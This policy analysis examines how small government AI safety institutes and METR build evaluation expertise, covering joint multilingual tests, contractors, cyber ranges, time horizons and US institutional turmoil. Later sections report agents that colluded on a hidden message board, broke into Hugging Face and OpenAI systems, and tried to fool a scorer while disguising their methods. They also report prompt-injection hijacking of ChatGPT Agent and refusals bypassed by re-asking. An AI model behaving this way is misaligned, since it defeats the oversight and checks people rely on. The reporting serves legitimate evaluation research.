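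Members also have national interests to protect. In February 2026 NIST wrote that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. That is normal for a government body, but it gives other members a reason to keep some testing ability of their own.

### What the joint tests covered

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network has published three joint tests, none of them after July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024 that included results in Swahili and Yoruba. The pilot's report names only those three institutes, so it is hard to tell what the other members did.

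The next test, in February 2025, was the study of guardrails in ten languages that Singapore and Japan worked on. Seven other members also took part: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*).

They tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The English set contained 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts in all. Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language and used another language model to grade the answers. Each institute then had people check the answers in one to three languages, using a guide Singapore had written.

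The models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, though results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English ones. The safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In several languages, including Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, a model sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. Vij and colleagues concluded that automated grading was promising but still needed human supervision, especially when an answer mixed safe and harmful content.

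These findings are only indicative. The published results come from a single run in each language, and most languages had few people checking the answers. Some translations were also poorly adapted to the language, for example because they kept English names.

Language testing is well suited to shared work. No institute needed speakers of all ten languages, and Singapore's engineers had to set up the test only once. The models were publicly available and the prompts came from public datasets, so members didn't need special permission from a developer. Sharing a secret biology test of an unreleased model would be much harder. Some members still used outside help. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, part of its national science agency, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

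The third test, in July 2025, examined AI agents. The same nine members took part, and the United States did not. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 158 tasks in Singapore's part, half on fraud and half on leaks. The institutes gave these tasks to two models, one closed and one open, in nine languages.

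Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap. For example, a user might ask the agent to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do. The tools were simulated, so a mistake could not harm a real person.

Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues also found that in the network's other tests, the institutes that led a test ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. They found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests, though they could not tell whether either country had wanted to.

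This division of labour saves engineers' time, but a member that only translates and annotates doesn't learn to run or check a test. Adan and colleagues report that automated grading of the agents was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. India was not a member, and Kenya had little control over the grading tools, so the people most likely to notice errors in those languages could do little to correct them. The researchers want each participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a joint test. This would take more staff time at first, but more members of the network would later be able to take over a domain.

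Smaller groups have continued to test together. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, January 2026) describes a test in which the two countries' institutes found that agents could leak data during routine work, even without an attacker. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two partners can agree more easily than ten on a method and on who may see the results.

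Cooperation can also extend beyond the network's members. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a red-teaming challenge in which participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tested AI applications for data leaks in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. An event like this lets a small institute work with many native speakers for a few days without employing them.

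### Too many forums for too few experts

International work takes up the time of the people an institute can least spare. CSIS reported in autumn 2024 that the more established institutes employed about 20 to 30 people each, most of them technical experts. The G7, the United Nations, the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the International Organization for Standardization were also working on AI. CSIS warned that these bodies were competing for the time of a small group of officials who could credibly claim some expertise.

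Suppose an institute with 25 staff takes part in those five forums and the institutes' network, and each requires three weeks of work a year for meetings, travel and comments on drafts. That adds up to 18 weeks, less than 2% of the institute's staff time. But if only one senior specialist can speak for the institute on testing methods, she spends two-fifths of her working year on them. The institute's other tests must then wait for her or go ahead without her advice.

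CSIS wanted the network to meet regularly, perhaps every six months, and to do a few specific projects well rather than cooperate on everything. It also thought the network could supply technical knowledge to other international efforts, which diplomats often run, instead of repeating their work. Microsoft funded the CSIS report, and large developers would benefit from facing one common set of tests instead of ten, but the warning about staff time doesn't depend on that interest.

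The French institute, INESIA, has since published advice for evaluators with limited resources. It recommends first asking what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Institutes could apply the same test to meetings. A meeting that produces another statement about the importance of cooperation would probably fail, while the network's guideline on automated tests would probably pass because members can use it in their own work.

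### Using other agencies' specialists

Governments can also divide the work at home. In October 2026, for example, British ministers announced a £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will be an independent nonprofit. Its first tasks are to detect new biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical countermeasures.

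The lab will work with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the defence ministry's research laboratory. It will also help the medicines regulator prepare for health emergencies and AI-designed medicines. EconoTimes' *UK Sets £165 Million AI Biosecurity Plan Ahead of Budget* (2026) reports that the wider programme includes another £65 million for biological surveillance and countermeasures.

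The lab's announced tasks don't include testing whether a frontier model would help somebody make a biological weapon, so it takes over little of the AI Security Institute's present work. But if ministers had given the institute the large new job of developing biological defences, it would have needed epidemiologists and vaccine specialists as well as people who test models.

A lab that relied heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic would be badly placed to decide whether their models were dangerous, which is another good reason to keep the two jobs apart. The help the two developers have promised makes up as much as two-thirds of the lab's announced support. It includes model access and credits but no cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's share includes computing power, and Anthropic's includes technical support.

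However, the lab and the institute will need to exchange information. People who work on detecting outbreaks know which pathogens are easiest to miss, and this would help testers write a realistic threat model. Testers know which parts of an attack the latest models can help with, and this should influence which defences the lab builds first.

The US institute took a looser approach, setting up a taskforce in November 2024 called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Energy Department's laboratories employ nuclear weapons specialists. A small standards body could hardly recruit its own and would have little for them to do between tests.

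A borrowed specialist still needs a colleague who understands AI models. A nuclear physicist can say whether an answer is correct and dangerous, but she may not know that a slightly different prompt would have produced a better answer. Her own agency pays her salary and can call her back at any time, including in a crisis, when it and the testing institute would probably both need her.

### DualChem, a test built with a contractor

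The company Scale AI mainly supplies training data to AI developers. In February 2025 the US institute chose it as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on the institute's behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The institute and Scale planned to develop tests in areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. A developer of any size could then have Scale test its model once and choose whether to share the results with institutes around the world.

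Scale AI argued in its announcement that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be expensive and slow and probably still wouldn't meet demand. The company had an interest in saying so, but the US centre's small budget gives the argument some force.

The agreement was a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement, which allows an American agency and a company to do research together. The agency can contribute staff and facilities but can't pay the company. Scale presumably benefits through its reputation and later business.

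The partnership's first test appeared more than 20 months later, on 28 October 2026. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions that could serve either legitimate research or harm, on subjects such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemistry experts wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Sehwag told FedScoop that a typical question might ask how to synthesise a protein, since the same process can produce a useful material or a dangerous one.

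Scale tested more than 30 frontier models. On average they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry on dual-use chemistry tasks. They scored about 32% without a model's help and about 48% with it.

The models often identified a question as potentially harmful but usually answered it anyway. Sehwag had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. Developers therefore can't assume that a model will refuse a question it has identified as risky. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also matched the experts' only weakly.

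The centre and other government experts helped decide what the test should cover and how to classify the questions. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale has kept the test data private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

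DualChem is good evidence that a small centre can obtain a substantial test without employing everyone who builds it, but weaker evidence that it can do so quickly. Fenkell said that Scale "could easily" build similar tests in any domain the government cares about. If four more domains each took 20 months, one after another, the last test would arrive almost seven years after work began. Scale could work on several at once, and later tests should go faster, but models would change a great deal even in the time DualChem took.

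Relying on one contractor creates other problems. Scale may want to sell training data to the companies whose models it tests, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. It also signed an agreement with South Korea's institute in October 2025 (Scale AI, 2025). If several institutes use the same contractor, its mistakes may appear in all their results, and each institute will think the others' results confirm its own.

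### What a government must know to judge a contractor's test

A government that contracts out a test still has to know whether the test measures the right thing. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends asking who the attacker is, what that person can already do, and which obstacle the model removes. DualChem's human participants had chemistry degrees, so their results may not apply to a complete novice or to an experienced weapons chemist. A minister also can't tell from a rise in correct answers from 32% to 48% whether anybody could now make a weapon. Somebody in government has to know which steps in making one stop real attackers, and whether the additional correct answers concerned those steps.

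The government also needs someone who understands experiments and can ask how many people took part in the DualChem study, how long they had, and whether those without a model could search the web. If those people couldn't, the study would overstate how much the model helps, because a real attacker could search the web.

A government must also notice when a test has become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology benchmarks were no longer informative and that recent gains came mainly on difficult ones. A government that looked only at the average score could miss this. It needs a measurement specialist to find the questions that still distinguish between models, and a chemist or biologist to judge whether those questions matter.

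Checking a contractor's grading takes much less time than writing the test. If 30 models each answered 600 questions once, they would produce 18,000 answers. A government chemist could check a 1% sample in 30 hours, at ten minutes per answer. She could also write a few new questions and see whether the models did about as well on them. The government should insist on having its own copy of the questions and should have an engineer who can run them. Otherwise, it will need the contractor's help every time a developer releases a model.

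An institute that covers five domains and shares the testing with others might need two specialists in each domain, plus three people who work across all five on engineering, statistics and contracts, for a total of 13. Doing all the testing itself would take at least 20 people, at a minimum of four per domain. Sharing therefore saves only about a third, and less if the government has to pay the contractors' costs.

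People who only review other people's tests may gradually get worse at reviewing them. They won't have seen an agent find an unexpected way to cheat, or a carefully written question fail because every model misread it. Contractors may also lack the clearance to see the intelligence that the most sensitive tests depend on. An institute that contracts out most of its testing should therefore keep building its own tests in at least one domain, preferably one that relies on classified information.

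## Whether small teams have built deep expertise

An institute spread too thin would probably produce work that any competent group could assemble from public benchmarks. A team with deeper expertise invents its own methods, and other researchers use its tools or reproduce its results. It finds flaws that developers then fix, and it finishes its tests early enough for people to act on the results.

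Each of these signs can mislead. Evaluators may adopt free software because it is convenient. A team can find flaws only in models that companies let it examine. It can also finish a test quickly by making the test easy. Work that shows several of these signs is more convincing than work that shows only one.

The UK institute does well at building tools and finding flaws in models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Outside users of its Inspect software now include METR, an American nonprofit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

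Companies seldom disclose which flaws a government tester found, but OpenAI did so in September 2025. Staff at the US centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. By combining them with a trick that hijacks an agent's instructions, they could take control of a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The work required people who understood both ordinary software security and the behaviour of AI agents, and the centre had them despite its small size. OpenAI also said that the UK institute had sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

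### Cyberattack

The UK institute has published more about cyberattack than about any other severe risk. In 2024 it relied on capture-the-flag puzzles. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that staff were moving on from these puzzles because they were unrealistic and too simple, and took little account of the monitoring that real defenders use. The institute began to build cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to attack from first point of entry to final goal.

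It used both kinds of test in the summer of 2026 to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. Staff matched each open model with the closed model it most resembled and counted the months between their releases. The token limits in the table capped how much text a model could read and write in one attempt.

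| | Short tasks | "The Last Ones", a cyber range |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 70 tasks at four levels, from non-expert to expert | A 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines |
| Human time | Not given | About 20 hours for an expert (estimate) |
| Attempts | 5 per task | 10 runs per model |
| Limit per attempt | 2.5 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with models released 4 months earlier | Level with a model released almost 7 months earlier |
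| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with a model released 5 months earlier | Below a mid-range model released 7 months earlier |

The institute concluded that the best open model was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, it had estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to prepare before anyone may be able to run a similar model without safeguards. During testing, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and staff got past the refusals by asking again.

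The evidence that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed is weaker than the evidence that it is short. The two ranges overlap, and the recent one is based on only two open models. The closed models used for comparison came out about three months apart, so an open model slightly better or worse than GLM-5.2 could have changed the result by about three months. The institute gives less weight to the ranges because it has few of them. It also warns that the gap may not stay this short, since two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026 and no open model in the study had matched them.

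Still, this is original work on a question that ministers need answered, and it was fast. GLM-5.2 came out in June, and the institute published before the end of July. But in mid-2026 the cyber ranges still lacked active defenders and the defensive tools that Ghanem had planned to add.

The next range, Zero Energy, was harder. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route through it, so an agent has to find weaknesses that the testers may not know about. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6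 Sol, failed every time.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra only in November. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance. It had tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, but expects to test other companies' models later.

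The AI Security Institute did this two months after ending the pause in its riskiest cyber tests. During the pause, it says, it had to restrict agents' internet access, set up live monitoring of tests and rethink how it designs them. A team with only one or two cyber specialists could hardly have done all that and published a new result so soon.

But the institute's staff had outside help with the ranges. They consulted the National Cyber Security Centre when they built the harder ones, and they hired a security company, SpecterOps, for earlier ones. The company's sales page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*, quotes the institute thanking it for ranges that were "foundational" to the institute's research on long attacks. Building a network that resembles a real company's is a separate skill. The institute's expertise lies more in knowing what to ask for and how to interpret an agent's behaviour in the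 range.

### The US centre and Chinese models

In September 2025 the US centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models were generally more capable, especially at software engineering and cyber tasks. In the centre's security tests, one DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

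The comparison covered capability, cost, security and political censorship, which is a lot for so small a centre. Much of it used existing benchmarks that another laboratory could have run. The hijacking tests took more original work because they required building simulated settings in which an agent could be tricked into, for example, sending a phishing email. They also used the same skills as the attack on ChatGPT Agent. The centre's strongest published work is therefore mostly in the security of AI agents, and its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British institute was also about cyber.

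Anyone could download the DeepSeek models, so the centre needed no company's permission to test them or to publish the results. That makes foreign open models a good subject for a small public team. For the same reason, these evaluations are little evidence of how well the centre tests unreleased American models, work that only a government centre with special access can do.

### Biology and chemistry

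By December 2025, UK AISI had found that models outperformed people with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols, and working out why an experiment had failed. Making such comparisons requires expertise from the staff, who also have to find specialists willing to take the same tests.

Outsiders can't check the results as easily as the cyber work. The tasks UK AISI describes in its report are part of a larger private set, and publishing the questions could help someone do harm or let developers train models on them.

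Good answers also don't show that a model would help a beginner in a laboratory, where much depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong. An uplift study with beginners can test this directly, but it takes months and needs laboratory space, supervisors and volunteers. By the end, the developer has probably released a better model. An institute has to choose between a quick written test and a slow study that resembles the real danger much more closely, and it needs scarce biologists for both.

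### Persuasion

UK AISI's best-known research outside security is its study of how chatbots change people's political opinions, which *Science* published in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain took part in three experiments with 19 language models, on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far the conversations moved people's views and checked the accuracy of about 467,000 claims the models made.

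Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Making a model larger, or letting it tailor its arguments to the individual, mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The paper had ten authors, including researchers from Oxford and MIT. The study was enormous by academic standards, but a small team can recruit tens of thousands of participants through online panels, and this one used language models to check the claims. The findings should stay useful for longer than a score for one model, because they concern methods that developers can apply to any model. One limitation is that people paid to discuss politics with a chatbot may be more attentive than they would be at home.

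An institute with a strictly narrow mandate would probably never have run this study. It is hard to tell whether the study took anything away from the institute's work on cyber or biology, since psychologists can't easily move to either field. University partners supplied some of the expertise, so the study is better evidence that a government team can lead deep research in an extra domain than that it can staff that domain alone.

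### METR: how much focus explains

METR is a useful comparison because it works on fewer subjects. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) lists three areas of work: assessing the risk that people lose control of advanced AI, measuring the abilities that could lead to this, and checking how well automated monitors catch bad behaviour. All three belong to roughly one risk domain. METR doesn't test whether AI can help people work with pathogens, and it has no ministers to brief or international network to coordinate.

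Its main invention is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR times people on a large set of tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form

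chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report with 11 named contributors, gives the latest results. The best public models could complete tasks of up to about 27 hours on a new, harder set, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The maximum task length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

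Others use the method widely. The research group Epoch AI republishes the data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues against relying on the chart but acknowledges that researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it constantly and that Transformer itself often cites it. The UK institute has applied the idea to hacking. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber time horizon, based on tasks a model completes 80% of the time, doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months.

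METR also publishes enough data for outsiders to check its work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons themselves by 28–47%. This independent check therefore supports METR's estimate of how fast AI is improving more strongly than its estimate of how capable any one model is.

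Naam (2026) raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published on real work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam used another index to get the extrapolated horizons, so he was partly criticising what others have done with the chart. But real work is messier than tasks with checkable answers, and designing a benchmark more carefully doesn't remove that difference.

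The time horizon succeeded partly because METR worked on one question for years. It kept timing people, adding tasks and improving the same measure while governments changed their institutes' names and duties. Special access can't explain the success, because the November report covers models that anyone can pay to use. METR may also have benefited from being in Berkeley, close to the leading companies and the people who have worked for them, and from not having to follow civil service pay scales. One example isn't enough to tell how much each of these contributed.

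### METR: how much access explains

METR's other major work of 2026 depended from the start on access granted by OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. The Redwood researcher was working for METR under contract. The newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI had no obligation to allow the investigation.

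Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found in six days at OpenAI's offices that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had set up a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they aimed to find out how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

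The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the hidden text, and they put enormous effort into disguising their method. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have passed much earlier by submitting an answer they had already worked out. Discovering this required knowledge of how evaluations work, and METR's specialisation surely helped. But no expert could have discovered it without the agents' private reasoning, which OpenAI had to hand over.

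The pace of the investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI first offered the researchers two days, then invited them back twice and gave them more transcripts to fill gaps they had pointed out. They published on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope, excluding the agents' later break-in to its own infrastructure and its plans for preventing another attack.

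The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A government institute that depends on voluntary access faces the same pressure, and also has to worry about losing access to the unreleased models it tests every month.

Even when outside evaluators have generous access to a company, the public can be left with little of their evidence to check. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR had at least secured the right to tell readers that important evidence was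 missing.

These cases weaken the argument that a narrow mandate is enough to make an institute expert. A narrow mandate would help an institute develop a measure like the time horizon, but it would not have got anyone into OpenAI's offices.

### What AI agents add to a small team

Three people could not have read all the evidence from the OpenAI incident, which included about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and the message board. They gave most of the reading to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers say the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had without that help.

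The agents' work was often poor. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The main model the researchers used, GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to accept the attacking agents' account of what they were doing. It had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to protect the attacking agents, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

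The three researchers used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for one investigation, which the company gave them. That is about 4% of the US centre's annual budget. An institute that wants its staff to work this way will need either a larger computing budget or gifts from the companies it examines.

Running a finished test costs much less than building one. One full run on The Last Ones cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so ten runs cost less than $1,000. At those prices, an institute can repeat a test on every important new model. Most of the expense lies in building a test worth repeating, and AI has helped less with that. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its staff judge them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models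 can still save a lot of time by writing the code for a test that a person has thought of, and they may soon design better tests themselves.

Meanwhile, new models are outgrowing the tests more quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most tasks behind the original time horizon took people eight hours or less, which left few that the newest models couldn't do. This made the estimates much less precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR built harder tasks in response, but still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of its November report.

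Part of the difficulty is the time it takes to measure how long people need for long tasks, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose METR wanted to time three people on each of 50 tasks. This would take 150 hours if each task took an hour, but 4,050 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work, if each took 27 hours. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year, and timing people on tasks of matching length would take about 25 years of one person's work. AI can't do this work, because the purpose is to find out how long people take.

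Evaluators can estimate the human times instead, as METR already does for some long tasks. ErnestScribbler calculated that if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Cyber ranges avoid some of this problem because testers can count how far an agent gets without timing anybody, but they also become less useful as models improve. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of these ranges. By December, one OpenAI model had failed every attempt at the institute's hardest range, and a later one had succeeded at every attempt. From results like these, testers can tell that the models have passed a certain level, but not by how much.

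The earlier example of a narrow 30-person institute shows how these effects might combine. Each of its four teams had 7.5 people, who spent half their time building tasks and could carry out eight deep tests a year. Suppose AI agents halve the work in each deep test, while harder models push the share of time spent on building from a half to two-thirds. Each team could then carry out 11 deep tests a year, up from eight but well short of the 16 it could manage if task-building took no more time than before. The time of its most experienced test designers would limit how much each team could do.

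### Where institutes have published little

The institutes have published a lot about cyberattacks and little about almost any other subject. The UK institute has published much less about its biology tests than about its cyber tests. The US centre names biological security as one of its main subjects but has published far more on software and AI agents. Several smaller institutes seem to have published few model evaluations beyond their share of the joint tests.

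A lack of publications doesn't necessarily mean that an institute has done little. Some results are too sensitive to publish, like the British institute's 2024 biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A developer may allow a test only if the results stay private, at least until it has fixed the flaws. Writing for the public also takes weeks that a small team could spend testing the next model.

Cyber results are among the easiest to publish. The institute can announce that a model crossed a simulated network without explaining how to attack a real one, but a detailed account of where a model helped with a dangerous experiment might itself be dangerous. If ministers judged teams by their publications, they would probably favour the cyber and persuasion teams and cut the biologists, whose best work may never be published.

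Institutes could disclose more about their unpublished testing without revealing anything harmful. They could report how many models they tested in each domain, how many staff worked on the tests, and how many of their findings led a company to change a safeguard. Like METR, they could also state whether a company removed important evidence from a report. For the most sensitive work, a few outside scientists with security clearance could read the full results and tell Parliament or Congress whether the testing was sound.

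## What happened to the US centre as its tasks grew

The US centre's duties grew much faster than its funding. In June and July 2025, the Trump administration gave it two long lists of tasks, when its budget was about $10 million a year. In 2026, the centre lost two directors within three months, the administration reportedly stopped it from publishing test results, and White House officials became involved in running it.

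### Two lists of tasks and an executive order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the first list of the centre's tasks when he renamed the institute on 3 June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the centre the main government contact for industry on testing commercial AI. It also gave the centre jobs ranging from writing security guidelines to assessing how widely people use foreign AI systems, but included no commitment of extra staff or money.

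Seven weeks later the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan names the centre in about a dozen recommendations, judging by the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a congressional hearing. Most of these recommendations give the centre a partner, such as the intelligence agencies or DARPA, the military's research funding agency. Partners bring their own staff, but the centre's staff still have to attend meetings and read drafts.

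Under President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, developers of the most capable models can volunteer to give the government access up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order never mentions the centre. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and requires them only to consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the head of NIST. A draft from May had left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultation altogether, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, and the order doesn't list Commerce among those the director must consult on that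 decision.

| | June 2025 statement | July 2025 Action Plan | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; American and rival systems; backdoors and foreign influence | Adds radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; propaganda and censorship in Chinese models | No task named |
| Research | Evaluation methods, with other agencies | How models work inside, how to control them and how to make them robust, with DARPA; a hackathon | No task named |
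| Standards and guidance | Security guidelines; voluntary industry standards | Evaluation guides for federal agencies; standards for high-security data centres | Advice from Commerce, through NIST |
| Other duties | Contact with industry; American interests abroad | Meetings of evaluators at least twice a year; intelligence on foreign AI; incident response; protection of infrastructure | No task named |
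| Money at the time | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | About $15 million, a third of it borrowed |

For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the centre, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another $5 million, half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, brings the total to $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The loan probably explains the disagreement over whether the centre's budget is $10 million or $15 million. Borrowed money that runs out after two years is a poor way to pay for permanent specialists.

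Transformer also reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the centre's staff. If it was counting the 100 or so British technical staff, the American centre had about 30 people at most. If each of the dozen recommendations in the Action Plan took half of one person's time, together they would occupy the equivalent of six of those 30 people. The longer tasks, such as testing whether models can help with weapons, would each take far more than half of one person's time.

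The executive order doesn't name the centre but may have created work for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated and doesn't make clear which organisations should do technical work such as building benchmarks. By October, Reuters was describing the centre as having a role in the government's system for testing models before deployment.

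### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which had been fighting with the administration for months.

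Commerce gave a milder account. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. Mitchell's sources were also unnamed. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had properly started, but in both the government chose a director and dropped him almost at once.

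MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, which also relays the Post's reporting, says the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. If so, Commerce picked the head of the government's main AI testing body without making sure the White House knew his background.

Fall was an experienced science administrator who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *US AI Safety Agency Head Chris Fall Resigns After Three Months*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was interim. Fall may therefore have left roughly when he planned to, but if so, the centre had no long-term leader even before he resigned.

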